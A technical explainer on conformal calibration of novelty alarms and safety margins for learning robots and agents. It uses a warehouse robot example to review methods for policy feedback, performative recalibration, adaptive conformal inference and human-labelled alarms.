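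With these weights, the false-alarm rate falls from 50% to about 10%, below the 17% target. But the alarm never sounds for a very high score, even for a patch of lava. The p-value is valid but useless for detecting such hazards because, given how the robot chooses aisles, a new point is expected to have an extreme score. A robot that chose its aisle partly at random would lose less detection power, since it might have chosen this aisle even with the high score in its records.

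Keeping some data away from the learner is much simpler. If the robot chooses its aisle from one set of records and the designer calibrates on five other scores from each aisle, the choice carries no information about those scores. The false-alarm rate is again 1 in 6, and lava sets off the alarm. For a policy trained on separate data, the ordinary likelihood ratios are correct. The drawback is that the designer must split the data and make sure nobody later uses the calibration scores to adjust the policy.

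### Weights for any order of events

An agent that keeps learning from everything it meets has no separate data. Each new policy depends on all the earlier points, which came from earlier policies, and Prinster and colleagues call this multistep feedback covariate shift. Their general theorem covers it along with every other kind of dependence. Let f be the probability (or probability density) of the n + 1 data points in a given order. Then

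P(zᵢ is the new point, given the pile) = (sum of f over all orders that put zᵢ last) / (sum of f over all orders).

This is the definition of conditional probability, so it requires no assumption about f. Given the pile, the new score is a random draw from the n + 1 scores with these probabilities, and the weighted counting argument limits the probability of a false alarm to α. Averaging over all possible piles completes the proof. The score only has to treat the points symmetrically, which a frozen score does automatically.

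The earlier methods are special cases. For exchangeable data, f has the same value for every ordering of the data, and each weight is 1/(n + 1). For independent data with one policy change, the sums reduce to likelihood ratios. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is implicit in the 2019 work of Tibshirani and colleagues, who made an unnecessary assumption about f in their proof.

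An alarm can satisfy a guarantee that holds for every distribution and still never sound. In a steadily warming room, thermometer readings can only rise, so the highest reading in the set is certainly the newest. Its weight is 1 and its p-value is 1, so it doesn't trigger the alarm. This is correct if the warming is familiar, but the designer gets no warning however high a reading is.

The theorem is also hard to apply in practice because the designer must know f and the sums run over all (n + 1)! orderings of the n calibration points and the new point. There are about 3.6 million orderings when n = 9 and about 10¹⁵⁸ when n = 99.

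The problem is much easier when we know how the agent selects its data. Under multistep feedback covariate shift, f is a product of the probabilities that the agent selects each input xⱼ after seeing the earlier data and the probabilities of each response yⱼ to its input. The response probabilities don't depend on the order of the data, so they cancel. The selection probabilities remain, and the agent can calculate them because it does the selecting.

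The first n points are independent draws from one distribution, so their order doesn't matter. This reduces the number of terms after t steps of learning to (n + 1) × (n + 2) × … × (n + t), which is about 52 million for 32 initial points and five steps. Prinster and colleagues reduce it further by keeping only the selection probabilities of the d most recent steps. The same example then needs 36 × 37 = 1,332 terms for d = 2 and about 47,000 for d = 3. This shortened version is an approximation, so the theorem no longer guarantees its error rate.

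The method was tested on a simulated search for fluorescent proteins. At each step, an agent selected a protein from a complete library with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted quality), where λ sets how strongly the agent favours proteins with higher predicted quality. With λ = 8, the agent is about 2.2 times as likely to select a protein whose predicted quality is 0.1 higher. It then measured the protein, with some noise, and added the result to its data.

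In the first experiment, an agent with a simple linear model started with 32 proteins and took five steps in each of 1,000 repetitions. The two-step weights kept coverage at or above the target at every step for both red and blue proteins. Ordinary conformal prediction fell below the target, and so did Fannjiang's one-step weights at steps 2, 3 and 4. The second experiment used a neural network, 32 training points, 32 calibration points, λ = 5 and 500 repetitions. Weights that went back three or four steps met the coverage target at all ten steps, and going back four steps did almost no better than going back three.

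In the third experiment, an agent selected the examples it was most uncertain about for labeling. Three-step weights maintained the target over 70 steps in 350 repetitions. Three other methods fell below it, including adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the error level after each mistake.

These results are strong evidence that the short approximation captures most of the feedback, at least for agents that select each input directly. In the neural-network experiment, however, some prediction intervals were infinitely wide because the agent had moved too far towards proteins that its calibration data hardly represented. Prinster and colleagues found that limiting how sharply the agent could change its selection probabilities kept the intervals finite without losing coverage.

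A robot selects its next state less directly than this agent selected a protein, because the robot selects an action and the building helps determine what follows. The same factorisation still works if each whole episode is one data point, because the building's probabilities cancel. But the designer would have to work out which policy the robot would have learned from each reordering of its past episodes, and multiply that policy's action probabilities over every step. Prinster and colleagues tested no case of this kind. A robot that retrains on long episodes would need both long products and repeated training, so collecting fresh calibration data will often take less work than computing correct weights.

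## What happens when the threshold itself changes what the agent does?

If an alarm only monitors the robot, fresh calibration data repair its threshold after a policy change. But most alarms also make the robot take a detour, slow down or turn back when the score crosses the threshold, so the threshold is part of the policy. A new threshold leads the robot to different states, which makes the data used to set that threshold out of date as soon as the designer switches it on. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this closed-loop distribution shift. Other researchers call it endogenous or performative shift.

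The limit on the share of familiar episodes with any alarm still holds when the threshold changes what the agent does, because it depends only on events up to the first alarm. The change in behavior is a problem for false-alarm rates per state, agents that continue after an alarm, and safety margins that influence every action, such as the distance a robot keeps from obstacles.

### Recalibrating the warehouse robot

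Suppose the robot gets a new policy with more dock work, and it goes back to the aisles whenever the alarm sounds at the dock. If the alarm never sounded, it would spend 40% of its time there. A lower threshold sends it away more often, so for thresholds between 1 and 1.5 its share of time at the dock is

0.2 + 0.4 × (threshold − 1).

At the old threshold of 1.0, the robot spends 20% of its time at the dock, where half the scores exceed the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is 10%. The designer records new data at this threshold and recalibrates for a 5% rate. The new threshold t must satisfy 0.2 × (1.5 − t) = 0.05, which gives 1.25. But a threshold of 1.25 lets the robot stay at the dock for 30% of its time, so the actual rate is 0.3 × 0.25 = 7.5%. Further rounds of recalibration bring the rate closer to 5%.

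| Round | Threshold | Share of time at the dock | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 30% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 33% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 1.35 | 34% | 5.1% |
| Settled | 1.354 | 34% | 5% |

The threshold settles at 1 + √0.125, the only value that stays the same when recalibrated on the data collected under it. In every earlier round, the calibration was correct for the recorded data, and the error arose because acting on the new threshold changed the data.

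The threshold can also end up slightly too high. A designer who recorded the new policy with the alarm muted would see the robot at the dock 40% of the time and set the threshold at 1.375. With the alarm on, the robot would be there only 35% of the time and the false-alarm rate would fall to 4.4%, so the alarm would miss slightly more novel events than necessary.

### When the loop does not settle

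Whether recalibration settles depends on how much the threshold changes the dock share and how much the dock share changes the next threshold. Near a threshold of 1.354, raising the threshold by 0.01 raises the dock share by 0.004, which raises the next threshold by about 0.0017. Each round therefore multiplies the remaining error by about 0.17. Recalibration settles from any nearby starting point if this factor is between −1 and 1.

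Now suppose the robot has little work at the dock, but stops and waits for a person when the alarm sounds there, so a lower threshold means more time at the dock. Let the share of its time spent there be 1.45 − threshold. A threshold of 1.25 would be ideal, because the robot would spend 20% of its time at the dock and a quarter of the scores there would exceed the threshold, giving a 5% false-alarm rate. But the factor at that point is −1.25, so each round overshoots. Starting from 1.00, the thresholds run 1.39, 0.98, 1.39, 0.98, and the false-alarm rate alternates between about 26% and 0.6% indefinitely, however much data the designer collects in each round.

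Feedback in the other direction can make a falling threshold fall further. Suppose the robot learns to avoid places where alarms are common, so that its dock share is the threshold minus 1.05, or zero if the threshold is below 1.05. Starting from 1.20, recalibration gives 1.17, 1.07, 0.96 and finally 0.95. The false-alarm rate is then exactly 5%, with every false alarm in the aisles because the robot no longer goes to the dock. Starting from 1.40, the same loop settles at 1.30, with the robot at the dock a quarter of the time. Both results meet the false-alarm target, so the designer can't tell from the rate alone that the robot has stopped doing part of its job.

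### Calibrating on the worst state

A designer can avoid the loop by calibrating on a quantity that the policy cannot change. Dixit and colleagues did this for a four-legged robot crossing a room full of chairs. A pre-trained vision model draws boxes around the chairs, and the robot enlarges every box by a fixed amount in case the model is wrong. The model's error depends on where the robot stands, which depends on its route, which in turn depends on the size of the boxes.

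One method gives each room a single score, the smallest enlargement of the robot's bounding boxes that makes them cover every chair from every position in the room. A conformal threshold on these scores gives the enlargement to use in a new room. If the new room comes from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, the enlarged boxes cover the chairs from every position with the chosen probability, and therefore along any route the robot takes. The designer can retrain the robot or replace its planner without recalibrating.

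For an 85% chance of safety, the worst-case rule gave an enlargement of 0.73 metres, while a method calibrated on errors averaged over positions gave 0.02 metres. In 30 real arrangements of chairs, the robot stayed safe in 90% of trials with the larger enlargement and hit a chair in half of them with the smaller one. In 100 simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions with the worst-case rule but reached the goal slightly less often than with the other methods.

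The robot blocks only the area that successive boxes have in common, because a margin of 0.73 metres would block many gaps between chairs if each set of boxes were used separately. If every enlarged box contains the whole chair, their overlap does too, so the blocked area shrinks safely as the robot moves. An alarm has no obvious equivalent of this step, because each new state has its own score.

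The guarantee has two gaps. It relies on a fixed sample of positions, because nobody can check every position in a room, and the planner has to use the same sample. It also assumes that the obstacles stay still. If lorry drivers change their habits when the robot's policy changes, the conditions in the building depend on the policy, and the worst score measured under the old policy may not be the worst under the new one.

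For a novelty alarm, this method would give each building its highest score over all familiar states. In the warehouse that score is 1.5, so the alarm would never sound on a familiar state under any policy. It would also miss a patch of lava that scores 1.4, which the settled threshold of 1.354 would catch. Using the highest score in each zone instead gives thresholds of 1.0 in the aisles and 1.5 at the dock. These thresholds still don't depend on the policy, and they recover most of the lost detection in the aisles. For a 5% guarantee in a new warehouse, the designer would need at least 19 comparable warehouses to calibrate on.

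### Leaving room for the next policy

A safety margin can be smaller if it only has to cover one policy update. The controllers in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* keep a system safe by allowing for an error of up to r in their model of the system's motion. The designer estimates r from the largest model error in each calibration episode. But changing r changes the controller, which changes the episodes and therefore the errors used to estimate r.

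A small example in the paper shows that ignoring this circularity can make a safe system unsafe. An object moves along a line and must stay to the right of zero. The model has the controls backwards, so a command that should push the object right pushes it left. The calibration policy happens to issue only commands that move the object right, and every calibration episode is safe. The designer then adds the calibrated margin to a safety controller. The controller commands a push away from zero, which moves the object past zero instead. With the paper's settings, the calibrated error bound should have held in 90% of new episodes, but it held in none, and every episode became unsafe.

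The proposed remedy assumes a limit on how far an update can move the scores. Take two runs with the same starting state, one under the old margin r_old and one under a new margin r. The assumption is that the largest error in the new run exceeds that in the old run by at most κ × |r − r_old|. If q is the conformal threshold from episodes under the old margin, a new margin is valid for its own episodes when

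r ≥ q + κ × |r − r_old|.

Suppose the old margin is 1.0 and κ is 0.3. If the new data give q = 1.2, the smallest valid margin is (1.2 − 0.3 × 1.0)/0.7, or about 1.29. If they give q = 0.8, it is (0.8 + 0.3 × 1.0)/1.3, or about 0.85. The rule therefore raises the margin by more than the data suggest and lowers it by less. The paper proves that the margins settle near a fixed value if κ is below 1/3, because each round multiplies the error by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), apart from sampling noise.

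The researchers tested the rule on a simulated vehicle in a maze of 17 obstacles, with 200 calibration episodes per round and κ = 0.3. The model error was meant to exceed the margin in at most 10% of episodes. With a margin calibrated only once, the error exceeded it in 33.2% of episodes. Recalibrating every round without allowing for the update reduced this to 12.8%, and the full rule reduced it to 0.2%, which was much stricter than the target required. All three methods avoided every collision, so missing the target had no practical consequence for two of them in this maze.

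*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the idea to teams of robots that affect one another. Robots on the same mission are not independent, so each mission contributes one score for each class of robot, just as an episode contributes its maximum. The designer can allow a few robots to exceed their limits. With five robots and one permitted violation, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five robots' scores. If no margin satisfies the update rule, the team returns to a cautious starting margin that the designer already trusts.

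In a simulation, three light and three heavy drones carried a load together over five rounds of 500 missions, with a 90% target. The final margins held in 99.9% of missions for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones. Over the five rounds, the light drones' margin fell from 1.5 to 0.16 newtons, but the heavy drones' margin only fell to 1.48. The heavy drones' scores were about three times as sensitive to changes in the margins, with κ at 0.32 compared with 0.11.

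The limit on score changes is hard to satisfy for an alarm. In these controllers, a slightly larger margin changes each action and score only slightly, but a threshold that triggers a detour changes the action abruptly. If a state scores 1.26 and the threshold rises from 1.25 to 1.27, the robot stays at the dock instead of leaving, and its next score could be 1.4 instead of 0.1. No small κ covers such a jump. The method would suit an agent that slows down gradually as its score rises better than one that turns back at a fixed score. Even for smooth controllers, the κ given by the paper's formula grows exponentially with episode length, although the designer can estimate a smaller value from data and accept a little less confidence.

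### Recalibrating until the threshold stops moving

When no such limit is available, the designer can run the loop from the warehouse example and wait for it to settle. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) does this for simulated vehicles that must cross paths. One vehicle predicts where the others will go and keeps a distance equal to the calibrated prediction error. The others react to it, so a new safety distance changes both their routes and the prediction errors.

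Their convergence condition generalizes the factor in the warehouse example. One constant limits how far the distribution of episodes moves when the threshold moves, and another limits how far the threshold moves when the distribution moves. If the product of the two is below 1, repeated recalibration converges to a single stable distribution. Binny and Dixit argue that the second constant is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but this is doubtful for rare alarms. When the waiting robot spends 20% of its time at the dock, one more percentage point there raises its average score by 0.005 but its threshold by 0.0125.

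With two vehicles, only one of which used calibrated distances, the target was for at most 15% of positions to fall outside the predicted regions. After a single calibration, only 0.3% did, and the vehicle was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck and completed 90.5% of its trips. Four rounds of recalibration, with the same total number of calibration episodes, raised the share of positions outside the regions to 12.4% and the share of completed trips to 96.5%. With three vehicles that all used calibrated distances, a single calibration left 40.4% of positions outside the regions, compared with a target of 10%.

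The three-vehicle loop met its target in the second round, with 9.8%, and then gave 11.9% and 11.0%. When the researchers ran it past their stopping point, the safety distances began to swing again, which suggests that the loop could not hold the stable point. Retraining the predictor in each round as well gave 71%, 27%, 12% and 7%. This was the best final result, but the early rounds were far from the target. The theorem guarantees convergence in the long run but does not cover the rounds before it.

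Binny and Dixit also smooth the updates by moving the threshold only part of the way to its newly calibrated value. For the robot that waits at the dock, going halfway each time turns the endless alternation into 1.00, 1.19, 1.249 and 1.250. Smoothing works there because the loop overshoots. It cannot stop a loop from diverging, because the smaller steps still go in the wrong direction. In the three-vehicle experiment, heavier smoothing reduced the swings.

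A designer who needs the error rate to stay below its target in every round can start from the safe end and approach the target slowly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, begin with a threshold at which no error can occur. In each round they choose the lowest threshold t that satisfies

error rate at t in the latest data + allowance for sampling error + τ × (current threshold − t) ≤ α.

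The last term guards against the shift the step itself will cause. The constant τ must be at least as large as the true sensitivity, which is how much the distribution of errors can change per unit of threshold. If it is, they prove that, with a chosen probability, the error rate stays at or below α in every round and ends close to α.

The waiting robot shows why the guard matters. If the designer starts with a threshold of 1.50, where no familiar state raises an alarm, the robot is never at the dock, so the data contain only aisle scores. Recalibrating without the guard would then set the threshold at 0.95, and the false-alarm rate would jump to 30%. In this example, each extra percentage point of time at the dock adds at most half a point to the false-alarm rate, so τ = 0.5 is enough. With very large calibration sets, the guarded thresholds approach 1.25 through 1.40, 1.32, 1.28 and 1.26,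 with false-alarm rates of 0.5%, 2.4%, 3.9% and 4.6%.

Li and colleagues tested the method on credit records, with simulated applicants who altered their details to gain approval. They counted an error when the method automatically approved someone who later fell seriously behind on payments, and they set the error limit at 30%. With 2,000 records per round, the method kept the error rate within the limit whenever τ exceeded the measured sensitivity of about 1.4, and for some smaller values. Larger values of τ led to smaller steps and more rounds. If there are too few data for the requested precision, the method returns the starting threshold.

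For a novelty alarm, that starting threshold is safe only against false alarms. The alarm rarely sounds at that threshold, so the robot would miss most hazards in the early rounds, when its designer knows least about the new policy. A person would have to watch the robot during those rounds. The designer also has to know τ before collecting the data that would reveal it.

### How much feedback a guarantee can survive

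*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies what any method can achieve when a deployed predictor changes its own data. It focuses on the equilibrium, where retraining on the data that a predictor produces gives back the same predictor. The strength of the feedback is measured by a number L. If two predictors differ by a distance d, the total variation distance between the data distributions they produce is at most L × d.

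As after a change of policy, the error rate can exceed α by at most the total variation distance between the calibration distribution and the new one. So if the designer calibrates on fresh data collected under a predictor within ε of equilibrium, the error rate at equilibrium is at most α + Lε. The researchers let retraining bring the predictor close to equilibrium, then hold it fixed and calibrate.

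This argument carries over to alarms with one change. In their setting the predictor moves the data and the final conformal threshold does not, whereas an alarm's threshold moves the data itself. The relevant distance is then the size of the last change to the threshold:

false-alarm rate ≤ α + L × (average size of the threshold's last move).

In the first warehouse loop, L is 0.4, because raising the threshold by 0.01 moves 0.4% of the robot's time from one zone to the other. When the threshold moves from 1.00 to 1.25, the limit is 15% and the true rate is 7.5%. When it moves from 1.33 to 1.35, the limit is 5.7% and the true rate is 5.1%. A designer who knows L can stop recalibrating when the moves are small enough, without knowing where the loop will settle.

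Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method can give a useful guarantee for every system with L of 1 or more. Their proof compares two hypothetical worlds in which each outcome is 0 or 1 and the predictor announces the probability of a 1. The true probability is a small amount ε above the announcement in one world and ε below it in the other, with both kept between ε and 1 − ε. Each retraining raises the prediction in the first world until nearly every outcome is 1, and lowers it in the second until nearly every outcome is 0.

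For any given announcement, the two worlds differ by at most 2ε. If ε is small compared with 1/n, then n observations cannot reliably distinguish them. But the two worlds have opposite outcomes at equilibrium, so a method that predicts only one outcome will almost always be wrong in one of them. The only safe prediction set contains both outcomes, so it doesn't indicate which will occur. More data don't help, because for any n there is a pair of worlds too similar to distinguish.

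A guarantee is possible when L is below 1, but it requires more data. A small error in the predictor changes the data, which adds to the error in the next predictor, and so on, until the total is 1/(1 − L) times the original error. Since halving a statistical error takes four times as much data, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². That is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. A method that assumes less about the system may need data in proportion to 1/(1 − L)³, which is 8 times as much at L = 0.5 and 1,000 times as much at L = 0.9.

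The simulations support the pattern for L from 0 to 0.7. The number of observations needed to bring the excess error below 2 percentage points closely followed 107/(1 − L)² + 97. That is about 204 observations without feedback and 525 at L = 0.5, or 2.6 times as many. The increase is less than the fourfold rise in 1/(1 − L)² because the 97 doesn't depend on L. In a test on credit records with simulated responses, intervals calibrated on historical data covered far less than the intended 90% once the feedback was strong. Intervals calibrated near equilibrium stayed close to 90% but were much wider.

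The amplification also applies to alarms. In the first warehouse loop, a designer who set each threshold 0.01 too high would end up about 0.012 above the correct value, because each round keeps 17% of the previous error. If each round kept 90%, the final threshold would be 0.1 too high.

The impossibility result applies less directly to novelty alarms. It concerns prediction sets, and when the novelty score is based on prediction error, a set that contains every outcome corresponds to an alarm that never sounds. A novelty alarm faces the same obstacle if "familiar" means whatever the agent usually encounters once its policy has settled. The designer is better off if they can specify in advance that lava is never familiar, because an alarm on lava is then correct in any world.

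The result also covers only guarantees that hold for all systems at once. The waiting robot, for example, has L = 1, yet moving its threshold halfway each time leads to the right value. For a threshold, L also depends on the units of the score, so multiplying every score by ten divides L by ten without changing the robot's behaviour. The factor that determines whether recalibration settles does not depend on units, so it is the better quantity to measure in a warehouse.

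In long episodes, the feedback can be much stronger than the share of changed decisions per state suggests. Mahrous and Di Pietro give the example of a bank that changes its credit threshold, which affects only applicants who score between the old and new values. Similarly, raising the robot's threshold from 1.35 to 1.36 changes its decision on only about 0.34% of steps, but small differences accumulate over an episode, as they do after any policy change. If scores are independent, about 29% of 100-step episodes contain at least one changed decision.

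Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend measuring the feedback in pilot deployments and, if it is too strong, weakening it instead of collecting more data. In the warehouse, this could mean answering the waiting robot's alarms faster. If the robot's time at the dock varied only half as much with the threshold around 1.25, the factor would shrink from −1.25 to about −0.63, and ordinary recalibration would settle.

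## Can the threshold be corrected while the agent is running?

Another approach is to adjust the threshold after each mistake while the robot works. Unlike reweighting, this doesn't require an accurate estimate of how the data will change. However, it acts only after an error has happened and somebody has recognised it, while reweighting protects the very next step.

### Moving the alarm level after each error

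The standard method is adaptive conformal inference, from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They designed it for prediction sets, but it carries over to alarms. The designer keeps the calibration scores and lets the alarm level vary. At step t the alarm sounds if the p-value is at most αₜ, and the next level is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ).

Here α is the target false-alarm rate, errₜ is 1 if step t produced a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a 5% target and γ = 0.01, a false alarm lowers the level by 0.0095 and any other step raises it by 0.0005. The level therefore holds steady on average only if one step in 20 produces a false alarm.

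Suppose for now that every state is familiar. The proof has three steps.

1. If the level falls below 0, the alarm cannot sound, so errₜ is 0 and the level rises. If it climbs above 1, the alarm always sounds, so errₜ is 1 and the level falls. A single update moves the level by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up the first T updates gives αₜ₊₁ at t = T as α₁ + γ × (Tα − number of false alarms).
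3. The number of false alarms therefore differs from Tα by exactly the change in the level divided by γ. Since the level stays within its limits, the false-alarm rate over T steps differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

If the level starts at 0.05 and γ is 0.01, this bound is 0.096 after 1,000 steps and 0.0096 after 10,000. It is this wide mainly because it also covers runs with too few false alarms. The level can only fall from 0.05 to about −0.01, so the number of false alarms can exceed its target by at most six, or 56 in total after 1,000 steps.

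The proof does not use a probability distribution, so the result holds whether the data shift because the robot changed its policy, learned from its calibration data or reacted to its own threshold. The waiting robot's false-alarm rate alternated between 26% and 0.6% under repeated recalibration. Under this rule it would average 5%, though it might still fluctuate.

In the warehouse, the robot switches from spending 10% of its time at the dock to 50%, and its false-alarm rate jumps from 5% to 25%. Bringing the rate back to 5% requires a threshold of 1.4, which only 1% of the old scores exceed, so the level has to fall from 0.05 to 0.01. With a step size of γ = 0.01, this takes about four more false alarms than a 5% rate would produce. At one check a second, the rate is back to roughly 6% within a minute. With γ = 0.001, the correction takes about 40 extra false alarms.

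Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on daily stock volatility, with a target error rate of 10% and γ = 0.005. They examined 12 stocks and showed results for four where a fixed level had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On those four, the adaptive rule's error rate over any two-year window stayed within the range expected if errors occurred independently with 10% probability.

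### Why errors can come in bursts

An ordinary conformal guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm on the next familiar state. A guarantee on the long-run average allows that chance to be zero for an hour and 50% for the next minute. An alarm that sounded on every twentieth step, regardless of its scores, would meet a 5% target exactly.

Suppose the warehouse robot spends a long time in the aisles and then a long time at the dock. In the aisles, the level settles near 0.10, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.95. When the robot reaches the dock, 55% of the scores exceed that threshold. The level has to drop to 0.005, and with γ = 0.01 the drop takes between nine and ten more false alarms than a 5% rate would give, most of them in the first half minute.

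The return trip triggers fewer alarms but is more dangerous. The robot re-enters the aisles with a threshold of 1.45, and the level rises by only 0.0005 per step. A patch of lava that scores 1.2 would go unflagged for the first 50 steps, although the aisle threshold of 0.95 would have flagged it.

The rule can also temporarily switch the alarm off. If a false alarm occurs when the level is just above zero, the level drops below zero, and no alarm is possible until 19 quiet steps have passed. This number is the same for every step size, because a false alarm always lowers the level 19 times as much as a quiet step raises it.

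The bound is weakest for short runs. Six extra errors in 70 steps add 8.6 percentage points to the error rate, and adaptive conformal inference missed its target in the 70-step experiment of Prinster and colleagues. A designer who cares about interruptions can apply the rule to whole episodes, counting an error for each familiar episode that contains an alarm, but T then counts episodes instead of steps, so the bound takes longer to tighten.

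### Choosing the step size

A large γ lets the level adapt quickly but also makes it fluctuate more. In the warehouse example, the correct level after the policy change is 0.01, and one false alarm at γ = 0.01 lowers it almost to zero. A small γ keeps the level steadier but leads to more errors after each shift. Gibbs and Candès show that the best γ grows with the square root of the speed at which the ideal level moves, and the designer doesn't know that speed.

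Later methods choose the step size γ from past performance. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) runs several copies of the rule side by side with different values of γ. It weights each copy by its recent performance and, at each step, uses the level from one copy drawn at random according to the weights. It always returns a little weight to the poorly performing copies so that they can recover when conditions change. An earlier method by Zaffran and colleagues also combines copies but counts old performance as heavily as new, so it can be slow to react when conditions change abruptly after a long stable period. The 2023 paper also addresses a criticism by Bastani and colleagues that the original rule may hit its average by swinging between levels that are too high and too low. The new method showed no sign of this on stock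 and COVID-19 data.

Another variant moves the score threshold directly, raising it after an error and lowering it otherwise. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates showed in 2024 that if the steps shrink over time at a suitable rate, the threshold settles at the right value when the data are independent draws from one distribution, and the guarantee on the long-run average error rate still holds when they aren't.

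*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) examines how much is lost by enforcing the average error rate when the data turn out not to shift. Even a perfect threshold produces a random number of errors. Over a million familiar steps with a 5% target, the count would typically differ from 50,000 by about 218. The constant-step rule with γ = 0.01 never allows more than six errors above the target. To stay that close, it has to keep moving a threshold that was already right, which makes alarms too rare after a run of bad luck and too common after a run of good luck.

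Gui and colleagues require the error rate after T steps to be within a constant times T^(−β) of its target α, so a larger β is stricter. They then measure the gap between the chance of an error and α at each step, and add up these gaps. If β is at most 1/2, some method can keep the total at the order of √T, which is as good as ordinary conformal calibration. If β is above 1/2, the total must grow at least like T^β. Over a million steps, leaving out constants, the total is 1,000 in the first case, an average gap of 0.1 percentage points per step. For β = 0.8 it is about 63,000, an average of 6 percentage points. Their method uses the ordinary conformal threshold and overrides it only when the running error count is about to break its limit. This seems the better default for a novelty alarm, since it leaves the threshold alone on the many days when nothing has changed.

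### Finding out which alarms were false

A stock price prediction can be checked against the next day's price. When a score exceeds the novelty threshold and raises an alarm, no similar observation shows whether the situation was truly novel, which is what the alarm was meant to detect.

If errₜ is set to 1 whenever the alarm sounds, the same proof shows that the alarm rate converges to 5% whatever the robot meets. Suppose the robot drives onto a lava field and stays there. The alarm sounds on each of the first six steps, which lowers the level from 0.05 to −0.007, and then about once every 20 steps. In 1,000 steps on lava, it sounds about 55 times and misses about 945.

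Limiting false alarms requires labels only for the alarms, and the person who responds to an alarm can provide its label. A silent step cannot be a false alarm, so its errₜ is 0. If the person confirms that an alarm was real, the designer should leave the level unchanged. If confirmed alarms changed the level, 1,000 of them on lava would raise it to 0.55, and the robot would produce about 50 extra false alarms once it was back on familiar ground.

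This version limits false alarms as a share of all steps except the confirmed novel ones. That total includes missed novel states, and if they make up half of it, the false alarm rate on familiar states can be twice the target.

The operator's verdicts also have to be right. If a tired operator dismisses a real alarm as false, the level drops, and the alarm fires less often in places like the one where it was just correct. Operators who have seen many false alarms are the most likely to make this mistake.

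### Random checks to limit misses

Misses raise no alarm, so a designer who wants to limit them also has to check some steps without alarms. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, do this for image classifiers. An expert labels every input that raises an alarm and a random 20% of the rest. Each miss found in the random checks counts as five. If 40 novel inputs raise the alarm and the checks find one that did not, the estimate is five misses in 45 novel inputs, or 11%.

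The system adds a safety margin to the estimated miss rate of each candidate threshold. The margin is wide enough to hold for all thresholds at all times simultaneously, with a chosen probability, so the system can reconsider its threshold after every label without weakening the guarantee. It then picks the threshold that raises the fewest alarms among those whose estimate plus margin is at most 5%. Until a threshold meets that limit, every input goes to the expert.

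The table shows how long this took in a simulation, depending on how common novel inputs were. The last column multiplies the first two.

| Share of inputs that are novel | Inputs before the first usable threshold | Novel inputs seen by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |

The system needed about 354 novel examples every time. Getting the miss rate within one percentage point of the permitted 5% took far longer. It took about 40,000 inputs when 20% were novel and 93,000 when 2.5% were. A warehouse robot that met one novel situation per shift would need 354 shifts, with a person judging all 28,800 checks in each. After that, the person would still have to judge a fifth of the silent checks, or more than 5,000 a shift. Judging fewer would save work, but each miss found would then represent more undetected ones, and the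 margin would widen. The method is much better suited to streams where novelty is common and mistakes have serious consequences, such as medical scans, than to a robot that rarely meets anything new.

The miss rate depends only on how novel inputs score. A policy change that alters the mix of familiar states therefore does not affect it, although the person may have to answer many more alarms. The guarantee fails if the novel inputs change. When the researchers switched to a harder kind of novelty after 50,000 inputs, misses exceeded the limit until the system adjusted. Estimating from only the most recent novel examples sped up the adjustment but left a wider margin. The proof also assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed mixture, but a robot's successive states are not. The experiments used a narrower margin than the proof does, with constants tuned by simulation.

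A fixed score limits how well any threshold can do, so *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also retrains the score on the novel examples that the expert finds. In tests that used a standard set of small photographs as the familiar class, the usual fixed threshold missed between 32% and 91% of novel images. In some settings, with misses held below 5%, retraining increased the share of familiar images that passed without an alarm by over 40% compared with adjusting the threshold alone.

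Retraining the score delayed the first usable threshold, because the margin must also allow for the changing score. When a new kind of novelty appeared, misses rose higher than with a fixed score, because the retrained score had specialised in the old kind. The proof covers a system that estimates the miss rate only from inputs that arrived after the latest retraining, but the experiments reused the examples on which the score had trained. This reuse makes the estimate too optimistic, just as letting an agent learn from its own calibration data does.

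### Labels from an expert who steps in

In robotics, a person sometimes takes over the controls, and each intervention shows what the robot should have done. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, use these moments as labels. Their score is the gap between the robot's action and the expert's, and their threshold q is the width of an interval around the robot's action. When a label arrives, the update is

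q_next = q_now + (γ / probability of getting a label) × (err − α).

The threshold q stays the same when no label arrives. If labels arrive on 10% of steps, each one moves q ten times as far as it would if every step were labeled, which makes up for the missing labels on average. The proof averages over which labels arrive, so a single run can exceed the bound.

The robot asks for help when its interval becomes too wide. In a simulated task where a robot carried a cup to a goal, the expert began to prefer a different goal in one of 15 rounds. The share of steps under expert control rose from about 20% to 60% in that round, compared with about 30% for a method based on disagreement among several trained policies. Expert actions fell outside the robot's interval at most 40% of the time, compared with 100% for the other method, and these rates later settled near 20% and 40%. A real robot arm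 wiping a whiteboard also asked for more help when the expert switched from straight strokes to zigzags, and it learned the new stroke more clearly after retraining.

The advantage disappeared when the expert stayed the same and the robot started from an unfamiliar position, a case closer to what a novelty alarm is meant to detect. Feedback calibrates the interval here, but the decision to ask for help still depends on a width limit that the researchers tuned by hand. When they set it too high, the robot might not ask at all.

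### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

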